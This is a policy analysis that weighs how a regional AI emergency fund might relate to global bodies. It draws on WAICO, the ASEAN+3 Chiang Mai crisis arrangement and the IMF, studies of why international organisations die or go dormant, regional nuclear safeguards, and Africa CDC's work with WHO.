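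Critics of fragmentation also worry that everyone will choose the most lenient forum. This is a serious problem for regulation, since developers can relocate. A regional fund does not license models, so it creates this problem only if its members offer developers lighter rules in exchange for money or access. It is more likely that a government will collect twice for the same damage or avoid a funder that demands better security. The fund could require applicants to declare their other claims and share its payment records with other funders. It should not treat every lenient condition as a fault, however, because a hospital may need payment before the cause of the damage is certain.

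Having fewer members helps a regional body act faster, but the decision rule may matter more. Any one government can block a ten-government board that needs unanimity, while a global body that has authorised its director to spend $5 million could act the same day. Speed is therefore a good argument for a regional fund only if its members agree to delegate some decisions in advance. Speed matters much less for research, where a month's delay rarely ruins a project.

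An institution is legitimate when people have good reason to accept its right to decide. Under subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the most local level able to handle them, a global body has the better claim to decide about dangerous models, while a region has the better claim to decide about its own repairs. But a regional fund still needs fair procedures, because the region's richest member may dominate it and victims may have no say in it.

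Finally, a second body can serve as a backup if the first fails. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 20 per cent chance of failing in an emergency. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 4 per cent. But the two bodies may share a weakness, such as the same cloud provider or the same contact at a developer. If a shared weakness that would disable both accounts for half of each body's risk, the chance that both fail rises to about 11 per cent. A backup therefore loses much of its value if it depends on the same suppliers. A regional branch is the weakest backup, because trouble at headquarters can cut off its funding and authority.

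The claims support regional emergency funding that complements a global body but is independent of it, at least while no global body can respond. They give less support to independence in research, where shared methods are valuable and speed matters less.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO is an example of a new body entering a field where the UN and others already work. It is open to all states and claims global scope, so it is not a regional fund, but it could become a partner, funder or competitor to one. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that, under the founding agreement, WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai and will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter.

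Observers disagree about WAICO's relation to the UN. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) calls it a push to shape governance "outside the United Nations system". But UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing ceremony, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of a 2023 Chinese initiative. His attendance suggests that the UN did not want to treat WAICO as an enemy, but it does not show that the two have agreed how to divide the work.

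Guey and colleagues considered whether WAICO would be a competitor to Western-led bodies, a complement to the UN or a coordinator for developing countries. They found the last reading the most convincing. They had coded WAICO and 14 other instruments and institutions by who may join, how developed their organisation is and what they emphasise. They measured emphasis with this index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

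WAICO scored +2.0, the UN's Dialogue and Panel scored 0, and the EU's AI Act scored −2.0. WAICO was the only organisation in the set to combine universal membership with a clear emphasis on sovereignty and development. The only other entry that did so was China's 2023 initiative, which is a declaration, not an organisation.

Guey and colleagues wrote their draft before the treaty was signed, so they had to rely on China's statements about a proposed organisation. They have not yet tested whether other coders would give the same scores. Their score for WAICO's formal organisation is already out of date. They gave it one point out of five, with a point each available for a public charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. Under the treaty, it would now get at least four on paper. One of their predictions, that members would mostly be developing countries absent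 from Western-led bodies, has held up fairly well so far.

The published WAICO treaty gives each member one vote in the council, which seeks consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority, according to Sytnik in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. WAICO covers only civilian uses of AI, and its permanent organs are the council and a secretariat. It has no permanent independent mechanism for scientific advice and no compulsory arbitration.

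Its money will come from annual dues, joint projects and council-approved voluntary gifts, including from companies and individuals. Sytnik notes that the treaty sets no limit on one donor's share and requires no public register of contributions. A large donor could therefore gain hidden influence even though votes are equal. She does not give a total budget or the number of ratifications the treaty needs to take effect.

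China was the first country to ratify. Its legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said WAICO had 38 founding members and would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, according to Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). None of these accounts mentions money for incident response, so for now WAICO is more likely to compete with a regional fund over training and research than over emergencies.

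WAICO already overlaps with two of the regions that might set up a fund. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* lists ten African states and five ASEAN members (Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar) among the 29 original signatories. The site is not authoritative, but its list matches The Next Web's count of African and Asian signatories. Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, including Brunei, Vietnam, Sudan, Tanzania and Togo, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). At least seven of ASEAN's 11 members and 13 of the African Union's 55 have therefore signed.

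This overlap makes WAICO a poor candidate for a formal link with an ASEAN fund. Singapore was still considering its invitation when Sytnik wrote, and the Philippines, Thailand and Timor-Leste are not among the 37 identified signatories. If part of the fund's money depended on a WAICO decision, these countries would be paying into a fund partly controlled by a body in which they had no vote. Even the seven ASEAN states in WAICO would have limited power. If all 38 founders ratify and a decision needs two-thirds of them, 26 votes can pass it and 13 can block it. The seven could not block a decision alone, but the 13 African states could if they all voted together.

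Outside powers may also penalise a region for its choice of partner. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance, in June and then became a founder of WAICO. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that states belonging to both could lose their place in the American coalition. The warning is only a draft, but a link to WAICO could put at risk any computing chips or model access that members of a regional fund need from American companies. A link to an American-led body could cause similar trouble with China.

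Complementing WAICO while staying independent would be less risky. China also plans AI cooperation centres for ASEAN and the African Union, according to *China Plants The Flag* in the newsletter aicentral. A regional fund could use such a centre to train responders without giving it any say over emergency payments. If the fund accepts money from WAICO or its members, it should publish every gift and limit any one donor's share, because WAICO's treaty requires neither.

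## East Asia's regional crisis fund and the IMF

East Asian governments have argued for almost thirty years about how closely to tie a regional crisis fund to the IMF. The United States and the IMF rejected Japan's 1997 proposal for such a fund. Since then, the ASEAN states, China, Japan and South Korea (ASEAN+3) have built a $240 billion arrangement in which most of what a member can borrow depends on an IMF programme. No member has ever borrowed from it. The arrangement is probably the closest precedent for a regional AI fund linked to a global body.

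### The Asian Monetary Fund

By the end of June 1997, Thailand had spent more than 90 per cent of its foreign reserves defending its currency, the baht. It stopped defending the baht on 2 July, and the currency immediately lost a fifth of its value. Panic spread to Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and South Korea. Han's *The CMI and CMIM* puts the five countries' combined loss at around 30 per cent of their GDP. The regional fund's research office co-published the book in which this chapter appears, so the chapter is well informed but not neutral.

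Thailand asked the IMF for help. At a meeting in Tokyo on 11 August, governments and international lenders assembled $17.2 billion, but only $4 billion came from the IMF. Asian neighbours and Australia provided $10.5 billion. The United States gave nothing, although it had lent heavily to Mexico two years earlier. In return for its loans to the region, the IMF demanded reforms that went well beyond banking, including privatisation and changes to labour law. Defenders of these demands said that markets would not regain confidence without the reforms. Many Asian officials considered the demands intrusive, and some governments came to fear that voters or investors would think less of them for borrowing from the IMF, a fear economists call IMF stigma.

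Japan presented its plan for an Asian Monetary Fund at the same Tokyo meeting, according to Han, while the New Bagehot Project's *Association of Southeast Asian Nations + 3* dates the proposal to September. The fund would have had $100 billion, half of it from Japan, and ten members, excluding the United States. It would have had a permanent secretariat, monitored its members' economies and lent in line with IMF programmes. Because members would have pooled their reserves in advance, nobody would have had to collect contributions during a crisis.

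The prospective members discussed the plan in Hong Kong in late September, with the United States and the IMF also present. Japan, South Korea and most ASEAN countries were in favour, China and Australia did not commit themselves, and the United States and the IMF were opposed. The opponents had two main objections:

- The fund would create moral hazard, meaning that governments would take more risks if they expected an easy rescue. The US Treasury thought Asian countries would use the fund to avoid painful reforms.
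- The fund would duplicate the IMF's work and weaken its central role.

Han considers these objections partly overblown, because the fund was supposed to follow IMF programmes and because Latin American and Arab regional funds had existed alongside the IMF since the 1970s. The IMF's small share of the Thai package also suggests there was room for another lender. The worry about moral hazard is harder to dismiss because, as Han acknowledges, nobody knew what criteria the new fund would use to approve a loan.

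The plan failed for other reasons besides American opposition. The IMF was already arranging Thailand's rescue, so Japan had little time to prepare the proposal or win over other governments. Eisuke Sakakibara, the Japanese official behind it, later said that Japan had lacked contacts with senior officials in Beijing. China may also have been wary of Japanese leadership, and it was seeking American support for its entry into the World Trade Organization. Han adds that the United States objected more to being excluded from the fund than to the fund itself.

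### From bilateral swaps to a collective agreement

In October 1998, Japan tried a more modest approach, offering $30 billion to the countries in crisis, including currency swaps with South Korea and Malaysia. In a currency swap, one central bank provides dollars in exchange for the borrower's currency, and the two banks later reverse the exchange. In May 2000, the ASEAN+3 finance ministers met in Chiang Mai, Thailand, and agreed to build a network of such swaps, called the Chiang Mai Initiative. By the end of 2007, it was worth $84 billion.

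The ministers disagreed about how closely to link the swaps to the IMF. Countries likely to lend wanted a close link, since the region had no body that could check a borrower's finances and a collapsing currency is poor security for a loan. China reportedly wanted every dollar to depend on an IMF programme, while ASEAN countries wanted a weak link or none. In 2001, the ministers agreed that a country could draw 10 per cent of each swap without an IMF programme, and in 2005 they raised this share to 20 per cent. The link also reassured the US Treasury and the IMF, which had blocked the 1997 plan but cautiously welcomed this one.

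Each swap was a separate contract, however, and each lender could refuse to pay. The initiative's first serious test came in 2008, when the global financial crisis hit South Korea. Its currency and stock market fell sharply, and its central bank was losing reserves. According to Han's figures, South Korea could have received at most $23.5 billion from its partners under the agreements in place in late 2007. If the 20 per cent rule applied to all of that, only $4.7 billion was available without an IMF programme. South Korea instead obtained a $30 billion swap line from the US Federal Reserve, which immediately calmed Korean markets. Chalongphob Sussangkarn, a former Thai finance minister, called the initiative "more symbolic than truly effective".

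The members responded by replacing the bilateral swaps with one collective agreement, the Chiang Mai Initiative Multilateralisation (CMIM). It took effect on 24 March 2010 with $120 billion in pledges, which the members doubled to $240 billion in 2014.

### How a member borrows

*Chiang Mai Initiative Multilateralization* (2022), a guide by the Philippine central bank, and Han's chapter describe the process:

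1. Each central bank signs a letter pledging a certain amount. It keeps the money until the members approve a request.
2. Each member has a drawing limit, which is its pledge multiplied by a number that is higher for smaller economies.
3. A member in trouble sends its request to two coordinating countries, which pass it to a committee of senior officials from finance ministries and central banks. The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), set up in Singapore in 2011, analyses the applicant's economy and recommends what to do.
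4. The committee should decide within two weeks. Approval takes two-thirds of the votes.
5. The other members pay in proportion to their pledges. A member can opt out with the committee's approval, or without it in exceptional circumstances, and the rest then make up the difference up to their own limits.
6. The borrower repays with interest, which starts at 1.5 percentage points above a benchmark rate and can rise to 3 points above it.

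Each country has 3.2 basic votes, plus one for every billion dollars it has pledged. The table shows the results for six members. The column for borrowing without the IMF uses the current de-linked portion of 40 per cent.

| Member | Pledge ($bn) | Multiplier | Drawing limit ($bn) | Without the IMF ($bn) | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 76.8 | 0.5 | 38.4 | 15.4 | 28.4% |
| China, without Hong Kong | 68.4 | 0.5 | 34.2 | 13.7 | 25.4% |
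| South Korea | 38.4 | 1 | 38.4 | 15.4 | 14.8% |
| Philippines | 9.104 | 2.5 | 22.76 | 9.1 | 4.4% |
| Vietnam | 2.0 | 5 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 1.8% |
| Laos | 0.06 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.2% |

Japan and China can borrow only half of what they pledge, so they take part mainly as lenders. Laos can borrow five times its pledge. The ASEAN members together pledge 20 per cent of the money but have 28.4 per cent of the votes.

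The de-linked portion, which a member can draw without the IMF, began at 20 per cent of the member's limit in 2010, then rose to 30 per cent in July 2014 and 40 per cent on 31 March 2021. For the Philippines, whose limit is $22.76 billion, that portion was about $4.6 billion at first, then $6.8 billion, and is now $9.1 billion, the same amount as the country's own pledge.

Each increase followed after the region became better at judging borrowers for itself. According to AMRO, the members monitored one another more closely at the time of the 2005 increase, and AMRO's own work contributed to the 2014 increase. For the latest increase, the members also accepted a framework for attaching policy conditions to loans. They disagree about going further because some doubt that a regional fund can fully replace the IMF.

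AMRO (2026) notes that a member can use the de-linked portion only if its whole need fits within it. The countries in the deepest trouble therefore get the least independence from the IMF. A Philippine government that needed $8 billion could ask its neighbours for it without involving the IMF. If it needed $15 billion, it could not take the first $9.1 billion and negotiate with the IMF about the rest. It would need an IMF programme, either already in place or expected very soon, before it could borrow anything.

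### Why nobody has borrowed

AMRO confirmed in May 2026 that no member had drawn on the CMIM since it began, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. When investors rushed to buy dollars in March 2020, the Federal Reserve again supplied them. Japan, Singapore and South Korea borrowed through its swap lines, and Hong Kong used a separate facility that lends dollars against US government bonds.

The most common explanation for why the fund has gone unused is its link to the IMF and the stigma that comes with it. Randall Henning, an economist at American University, argues in East Asia Forum that the main causes are the region's aversion to the IMF and disagreement between creditors and debtors about the terms of help. But the link cannot fully explain this, since no member has used the de-linked portion either. The rule about the size of a member's need may discourage larger requests, but it does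 not stop a country from requesting a small loan.

The disagreement between creditors and debtors may matter more because of the uncertainty it creates. A government that applies to the CMIM reveals that it is in trouble, and it may wait two weeks and then be refused. New Bagehot Project reports that in 2018 AMRO's own researchers listed doubts about whether lenders would approve and whether the system was ready to operate among the reasons it had not been used.

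Weak monitoring explains the lenders' caution better than it explains the lack of requests. AMRO is still developing its ability to design loan programmes, set conditions and assess whether a borrower can repay. Until lenders trust its judgement, they have reason to keep relying on the IMF's.

Members also had better alternatives. CSIS's *The Chiang Mai Initiative Multilateralization (CMIM)* points out that low interest rates in rich countries allowed many emerging economies to borrow from private investors during the pandemic. Only three CMIM members had swap lines with the Federal Reserve in 2020, but even a country without one may prefer other lenders to the regional arrangement. When Indonesia failed to get a line like South Korea's in 2008, it turned to separate swaps with China and Japan.

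AMRO's preferred explanation is that the region was resilient and had other sources of help. It notes that pandemic credit lines at two other regional funds also went unused. CSIS's figures support this explanation, since they show that members' reserves had roughly recovered by June 2020. However, members were resilient partly because they had built up large reserves of their own, which Han takes as a sign that they lacked confidence in the original swap network. Low demand for a regional fund can therefore result from distrust as well as resilience.

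South Korea clearly needed dollars in 2008, so its decision to seek them elsewhere suggests that the old network was too small and unreliable. In 2020, cheap money from other sources is probably enough to explain why nobody applied. The CMIM has not yet faced a crisis in which a member badly needed dollars and had nowhere else to get them, so nobody knows how it would perform in one.

### Whether an unused fund can prevent a panic

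A crisis fund can be useful without lending anything. If investors believe that a country can get dollars, they have less reason to rush to sell its currency, and it may never need the loan. Henning makes a similar argument about the IMF's precautionary credit lines, which it approves before a crisis. When he wrote in 2022, eight countries had qualified for these lines and only Colombia had drawn money. He argues that the lines nonetheless helped all eight avoid serious crises and borrow more cheaply. This is plausible, but the IMF approves the lines only for countries whose policies are already sound, and such countries would probably have done better than others even without them.

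South Korea's experience in 2008, when the Federal Reserve promised it dollars, is clearer evidence that such a promise can calm a market. But investors have less reason to trust a promise from the CMIM, because its lenders have to take the dollars from their own reserves, while the Federal Reserve can create as many as it needs.

Researchers could look for a deterrent effect in several ways:

- They could compare members' borrowing costs just before and after an unexpected improvement in the CMIM, using similar countries outside the region as a control. If the CMIM deters panic, costs should fall most for members whose drawing limits are large relative to their foreign debts.
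- They could check whether members hold smaller reserves than they otherwise would, since a government that trusts a common fund has less need to save on its own.
- They could ask investors and credit-rating agencies whether they take the CMIM into account when assessing a country.

AMRO does not claim in its 2026 paper that the CMIM has deterred a panic. The idea that such a fund can deter one is therefore reasonable but unproven, and a fund's supporters should not count every quiet year as a success.

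### Faster loans and paid-in capital

The CMIM's members have recently tried to address two of its weaknesses, its slowness and its reliance on promises. A new Rapid Financing Facility took effect on 11 November 2026, as the Bank of Korea confirmed in The Korea Times' *Revised regional currency swap arrangement takes effect* (2026). It is for sudden shocks from outside a country's economy, such as natural disasters and pandemics. According to *ASEAN+3 emergency financing facility takes effect* (2026), members can receive dollars, yuan or yen without qualifying in advance or meeting further conditions afterwards.

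A member can borrow up to 20 per cent of its limit through the facility without an IMF programme, or 50 per cent with one. For the Philippines, that is about $4.6 billion or $11.4 billion. A major AI incident might qualify if it left a country short of foreign currency, for instance by shutting down its banks' international payments. The facility would not help a ministry that only needed engineers and new servers.

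Setting up the faster lending facility took two and a half years. 오 reports in *'재해·팬데믹' 때 신속 자금지원…아세안+3 금융안전망 강화* that ministers decided on the facility in May 2024 and had an amended agreement a year later, but that the last of 27 finance ministries and central banks did not sign until 4 November 2026.

The other reform would give the CMIM paid-in capital, so that it no longer relied on pledges alone. Chang Yong Rhee, then governor of the Bank of Korea, argued for this in 2022. He thought members trusted one another to honour their pledges, but that this trust could break down if a crisis hit the whole region and each government wanted to keep its dollars.

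If all ten ASEAN members of the CMIM drew their full limits at once, they would need $126.2 billion, which the other members could cover with the $192 billion they have pledged. But if South Korea also drew its full limit, the total would rise to $164.6 billion, and the remaining lenders, Japan and China with Hong Kong, have pledged only $153.6 billion. Paid-in capital would prevent members from withholding money they had already transferred, but it would not cover the shortfall unless they also contributed more.

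The talks are progressing but have no deadline. AMRO's *Regional Resilience* (2026) reports that members have narrowed the options to models resembling the IMF's. In May 2026, ASEAN+3 (2026) endorsed a roadmap with a "flexible timeline". The members had agreed on three principles for the legal body that would hold the money, but not on a fourth, about its governance. They are discussing with IMF staff whether a central bank could still count the money it transfers to the fund as reserves. If it could not, joining would reduce its reported reserves.

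The members have held yearly simulations since 2013 and planned one for later in 2026 in which they would transfer real money. Thailand Business News' *AMRO and IMF Renew Agreement to Support Regional Stability and Capacity Building* (2026) reports that AMRO and the IMF have extended their cooperation agreement to 2029.

### What carries over to AI

Several features of the East Asian case would probably reappear in a regional AI fund:

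- **Creditor caution.** Members that expect to pay more than they receive will want someone to check each claim. Singapore might reasonably ask whether a neighbour's hospital failed because of an AI agent or because nobody had updated its computers.
- **Reliance on another body's assessment.** A region without its own experts will have to borrow someone else's judgement. The CMIM's members gained independence from the IMF in stages as they built up AMRO and their own rules, and an AI fund could similarly make more money available on its own authority as its technical staff proved themselves.
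- **Doubt about pledges.** If one agent attacks several members at once, each may want to keep its money and specialists at home.
- **Help from a powerful outsider.** The Federal Reserve rescued some countries and not others. A leading AI developer or its government might do the same, so a regional fund would matter most to the members with the weakest connections.

The main difference is that no AI body has anything like the IMF's money or programmes. When a CMIM member accepts an IMF programme, it gets an IMF loan and access to the rest of its regional limit. Its lenders get a detailed plan for repairing its finances, monitored by an experienced institution. A link to one of today's global AI bodies would provide none of this. If an AI fund copied the CMIM's rule about the size of a member's need, the country with the worst incident would get nothing until the global body acted.

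A CMIM member also repays what it borrows, whereas money spent on containing an AI agent is not recovered. Lenders worry about whether the borrower can repay, but contributors to an AI fund would worry more about whether the loss was genuine and whether the recipient would fix the weakness that caused it. They could check both without examining the country's whole economic policy, so an AI fund should need much narrower conditions than the IMF's.

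The timescale is different too. Two weeks is quick for a decision about billions of dollars, but an AI agent could spread through a health service in hours.

Finally, the deterrence argument mostly fails for AI. The existence of a fund may persuade investors to stop selling a currency, but it will not stop a malfunctioning AI agent. If an AI fund went unused for fifteen years, as the CMIM has, its readiness to respond would have to justify its cost.

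## Why some regional bodies keep a role and others go idle

East Asia's crisis fund has never made a loan, but it would still appear on a list of existing international institutions. Researchers who study how such institutions end have mostly counted which ones still exist, although a few have tried to measure whether those institutions are active. Their results, and the records of five regional bodies that have stayed active alongside a global one, give some idea of what an AI fund would need to avoid going idle.

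### How often international organisations die

In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) traced 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) were gone. Their average age at death was 23 years, and about half died within two decades of their founding.

She included only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. She counted an organisation as dead if its treaty expired, its members dissolved it, another body replaced or absorbed it, or it showed no activity for ten years. Replacement was the most common ending, with 61 cases. Members dissolved another 58 organisations and let 48 become inactive.

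Regional organisations died more often than global ones, 41 per cent against 28 per cent. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also estimated the difference with a Cox model, a standard way to study survival times:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h(t) is the risk that an organisation of age t dies at that point, h₀(t) is the same risk for a baseline organisation, x is a characteristic such as being European, and β is its estimated effect. β was 1.975 for European organisations, which makes their risk about seven times that of global ones.

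There are two reasons to discount that alarming figure when planning a regional fund. First, in the same model, organisations with geographically restricted membership have a much lower risk (β = −2.968), and nearly every regional body restricts its membership this way. When the two effects are added, a European body is safer than a global one open to every state. The model probably cannot separate two characteristics that occur together so often, so the plain percentages are a better guide. Second, the regional effect is no longer statistically significant when Eilstrup-Sangiovanni treats replaced and merged organisations as survivors. This may be because governments reorganise regional bodies more often than global ones but do not abandon them more often.

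Larger organisations were less likely to die. Each additional member was associated with a risk about 3 per cent lower, although size may be partly a result of success, since successful organisations attract members. Technical and scientific bodies did better than economic ones. A ten-member fund that pays for technical work would therefore have its technical focus in its favour and its small size against it.

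Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's sample leaves out bodies that existing organisations created. An AI fund set up as an agency of ASEAN or the African Union would be one of these offshoots. She cites earlier research by Shanks and colleagues, which found that offshoots died at a significantly higher rate between 1981 and 1992 than organisations that states founded directly. She also did not compare budgets or voting rules, because they are hard to measure consistently over two centuries.

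In one of her historical examples, only three of the twelve regional organisations in Europe in 1914 outlasted the First World War and its aftermath. Two of the three were the commissions that kept the Danube and the Rhine open to shipping. Both had their own vessels and issued detailed navigation rules. The Danube commission also raised its own money by collecting dues from ships, and it could borrow from private lenders. After the war, the victors changed the membership of both commissions but kept the organisations, plausibly because nobody else could easily have taken over the work.

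### Staff, location and dormancy

Counting only whether organisations still exist misses those that exist but achieve little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, looked for these among 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013, scoring each one separately for each year. About 52 per cent of the sample was alive, 38 per cent was "zombie" and 10 per cent was effectively dead.

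All of these organisations aimed at least for free trade among their members, so Gray measured their output by trade. She used a gravity model, which predicts how much two countries will trade from the size of their economies, the distance between their capitals, and whether they share a border, a language or a colonial past. She then subtracted the prediction from the actual figure. Suppose the model predicts $10 billion of trade among an organisation's members in a given year. An organisation that meets at least once that year is alive if its members trade $11 billion and a zombie if they trade $8 billion. An organisation is dead if the *Yearbook of International Organizations* lists it as inactive or does not list it at all, however much its members trade.

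Gray attributes the differences to whether an organisation can attract capable staff and whether those staff have the authority to act. She had no direct measure of staff quality, so she used the extra pay the US State Department gives its employees for living in a difficult city. It was zero for Brussels, 25 per cent for Jakarta, where ASEAN has its secretariat, and 50 per cent for Freetown in Sierra Leone. Organisations in less attractive cities were more likely to be zombies or dead, and those whose secretariats had more independence in practice were more likely to be alive.

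This can happen slowly, as it did at the secretariat of CARICOM, the Caribbean Community. Its founders put it in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was fairly prosperous by regional standards. Guyana later became one of the poorest countries in the Americas, and violent crime rose in the capital. A 2012 review commissioned by CARICOM found that junior staff left once the job had improved their CVs, while many senior staff were past retirement age. An AI fund would compete with technology companies for staff, so a politically convenient but unpopular location could hurt it more than it hurt CARICOM.

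Trade is a harsh test of a regional body, since a secretariat cannot make companies export, and it can miss other useful work. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little on trade for fifteen years, then turned to security in 1990 and built what observers widely regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. Gray ran further tests to allow for such changes, and her results held up. She also acknowledges that members may design a body to lie dormant until they need it, though this is more common in security than in trade. An incident fund would be such a body, so low activity would be weaker evidence against it than against a trade organisation.

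Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, asked whether an organisation's design helps it survive. They sampled 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014, choosing at random within each region and policy field, and added a few prominent ones such as the UN and the IMF. At the end of that period, 89 of the 150 still existed, 36 had died, 16 had successors and 9 had become part of another organisation. Unlike Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, Debre and Dijkstra counted only the 36 as deaths.

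A secretariat of more than 50 people was the only design feature clearly associated with a lower risk of death. In the full model for 1945–2014, β for a large staff was −2.22, so a large organisation had about a ninth of the risk of a small one. Only four large organisations in the sample died. Three, including the League of Nations, closed because of events on the scale of a world war or the end of the Cold War. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, is more worrying for an AI body. It worked on computing, and it closed because its field was changing quickly and UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, was competing with it.

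Treaty clauses that let members withdraw, amend the agreement or interpret it loosely had no clear effect on whether an organization survived, although negotiators often work hard on them. Majority voting was associated with a higher risk of death at first and a lower risk after roughly ten years.

The result on staff size is less certain than it looks. Debre and Dijkstra had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the other 50 had failed. They coded an organisation as small if they found no sign of a sizeable staff, so some failed organisations may count as small only because they left few records. Governments also give more staff to bodies they already value, so growing past 50 employees would not by itself protect a fund.

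The researchers disagree about whether outside shocks kill international organisations. In a follow-up study, *What Kills International Organizations?*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that shocks are a leading cause of death, whereas Debre and Dijkstra found no significant effect from war between members, economic decline or shifts in power. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that shocks mostly kill organisations with small secretariats. This would reconcile the two findings and mean that a new regional AI fund would be vulnerable.

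### When the institution and its work part ways

An organisation can stop working for years without shutting down for good. The Arab Maghreb Union, a trade organisation in North Africa, held no full meetings between 1994 and 2012. A strict rule that treats ten years of inactivity as the end of an organisation would count the union as having ended and then restarted.

An organisation's work can also continue after the organisation closes. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) examined 26 major organisations that governments had terminated and found that legal arrangements or assets continued elsewhere in 21 cases. The International Refugee Organization, for example, shaped the UN refugee agency that followed it. Smaller organisations are probably less likely to leave something worth keeping. Even so, a fund's members should care more about keeping responders, test methods and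 incident records in use than about preserving the fund's name.

Gray's later brief for the United Nations University, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (2026), proposes a simpler way to judge an institution's health. It compares an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record and assigns it one of four states: life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. Gray argues that stagnation is not always failure, because continuing to meet can preserve legal authority and working relationships until politics improves. This defence is reasonable for an institution that mainly produces cooperation, but weaker for an emergency fund, because a hospital with a compromised network needs responders who can start work at once.

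### Regional nuclear inspectors and the IAEA

Nuclear safeguards are checks that a country has not diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries them out worldwide, but two regional systems do much of the same work. These systems are the clearest cases of regional bodies keeping a role even though the global body is neither slow nor absent.

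Argentina and Brazil created the agency ABACC in July 1991, after a decade of improving relations and visits to each other's enrichment plants. In December they signed the Quadripartite Agreement with ABACC and the IAEA, which took effect in March 1994. According to Marzo (2021), in ABACC's account of its first thirty years, the two governments wanted to show the world that their nuclear programmes were peaceful.

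The non-profit NTI describes the system, which works roughly as follows:

1. Each government sends ABACC reports on how much nuclear material it holds and how that amount has changed.
2. ABACC's inspectors compare the reports with records at the plants, count items, measure material, take samples and check seals and cameras. ABACC can order a special inspection if the information does not add up.
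3. The IAEA verifies the results of this regional system, partly through its own measurements and observations.
4. ABACC and the IAEA each reach their own conclusion.
5. If a country broke the rules, the IAEA would refer the case to the UN Security Council.

ABACC has only about ten technical staff of its own and borrows inspectors from a pool of about 100 provided by the Brazilian and Argentine governments. Each country's inspectors check the other country's plants, which gives them a motive to look carefully. In 2011, inspectors carried out 110 inspections, 65 in Argentina and 45 in Brazil.

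In the text published by the IAEA, the parties say they want to avoid "unnecessary duplication of activities". The two agencies coordinate their visits, use compatible criteria and work together where they can. The agreement provides for joint inspections that involve personnel from both countries (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, 2012, *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers*). The inspectors can share a trip and instruments and still write separate conclusions.

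Euratom, the nuclear community of the EU's members, is older than ABACC. Its inspectors work for the European Commission and were already checking civil nuclear material before the community signed an agreement with the IAEA in 1973. The agreement took effect in 1977 and has the same aim of avoiding unnecessary duplication, according to the copy on Law Insider. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* describes the safeguards of both Euratom and ABACC as additional to the IAEA's, so neither region has replaced the global inspectors.

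A regional body can also shield its members from closer scrutiny. The Additional Protocol gives IAEA inspectors wider access to information and sites. Brazil has not accepted the protocol and argues that ABACC is a substitute for it, as Hiroshima for Peace notes. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control exports of nuclear technology, recognised the Quadripartite Agreement as an alternative to the protocol. The Argentine-Brazilian system is probably more trustworthy than either country's word, but it may not reveal everything the protocol would. Members of an AI fund could likewise cite their region's tests as a reason to refuse stricter outside evaluation.

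The division of work could still be useful for AI research. Suppose a regional institute runs 100 safety tests in local languages, and a global partner repeats ten of them, chosen at random. If 20 of the 100 results were wrong, the partner would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong result, with a tenth of the effort of repeating every test. This assumes that the tests give consistent results and that both institutes can use the same version of the model.

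The work of handling accidents is harder to divide in this way. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and its owner usually knows where it is, but an investigator may not know which AI agent caused an incident, and the developer may have the only complete records. Morse (2025) warns that policymakers rely too much on a few famous institutions, including the IAEA as a model for AI, and overlook differences in politics and in the kind of cooperation needed. The joint inspections are worth copying for planned tests, but they are a poor guide to the first hours of an emergency.

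### Africa CDC and WHO

Africa CDC is the African Union's public health agency. It began work in 2017 and became more independent in 2022, when African leaders also gave it the power to declare a continental emergency. It first used that power on 13 August 2024 because of mpox, a viral disease that was spreading from the Democratic Republic of the Congo into neighbouring countries. WHO declared a global emergency the next day.

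Declaring a day earlier made little difference to patients, but it strengthened Africa CDC's claim to leadership by establishing that it could judge an African outbreak without waiting for the WHO. In September, the two organisations avoided running competing operations by publishing one six-month plan for the continent, with a budget of almost $600 million and a joint team to manage the response. About 55 per cent of the budget was for work in affected and at-risk countries, and the rest was for support through partner organisations.

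The plan depended heavily on donors. The United States alone promised $500 million and a million vaccine doses that September, which nearly matched the whole budget. But governments often pay late, count vaccines towards their total or spend through their own agencies. The amount that reached the joint plan is not confirmed, so the pledges are weak evidence that the response had enough cash.

Africa CDC also relied on WHO for technical approval. Major international vaccine buyers were waiting for WHO to clear a product, and WHO approved the first mpox vaccine only on 13 September, a month after the continental declaration. An AI fund could face the same obstacle if it declared an emergency but had to wait for a developer or a foreign institute to confirm that a fix was safe.

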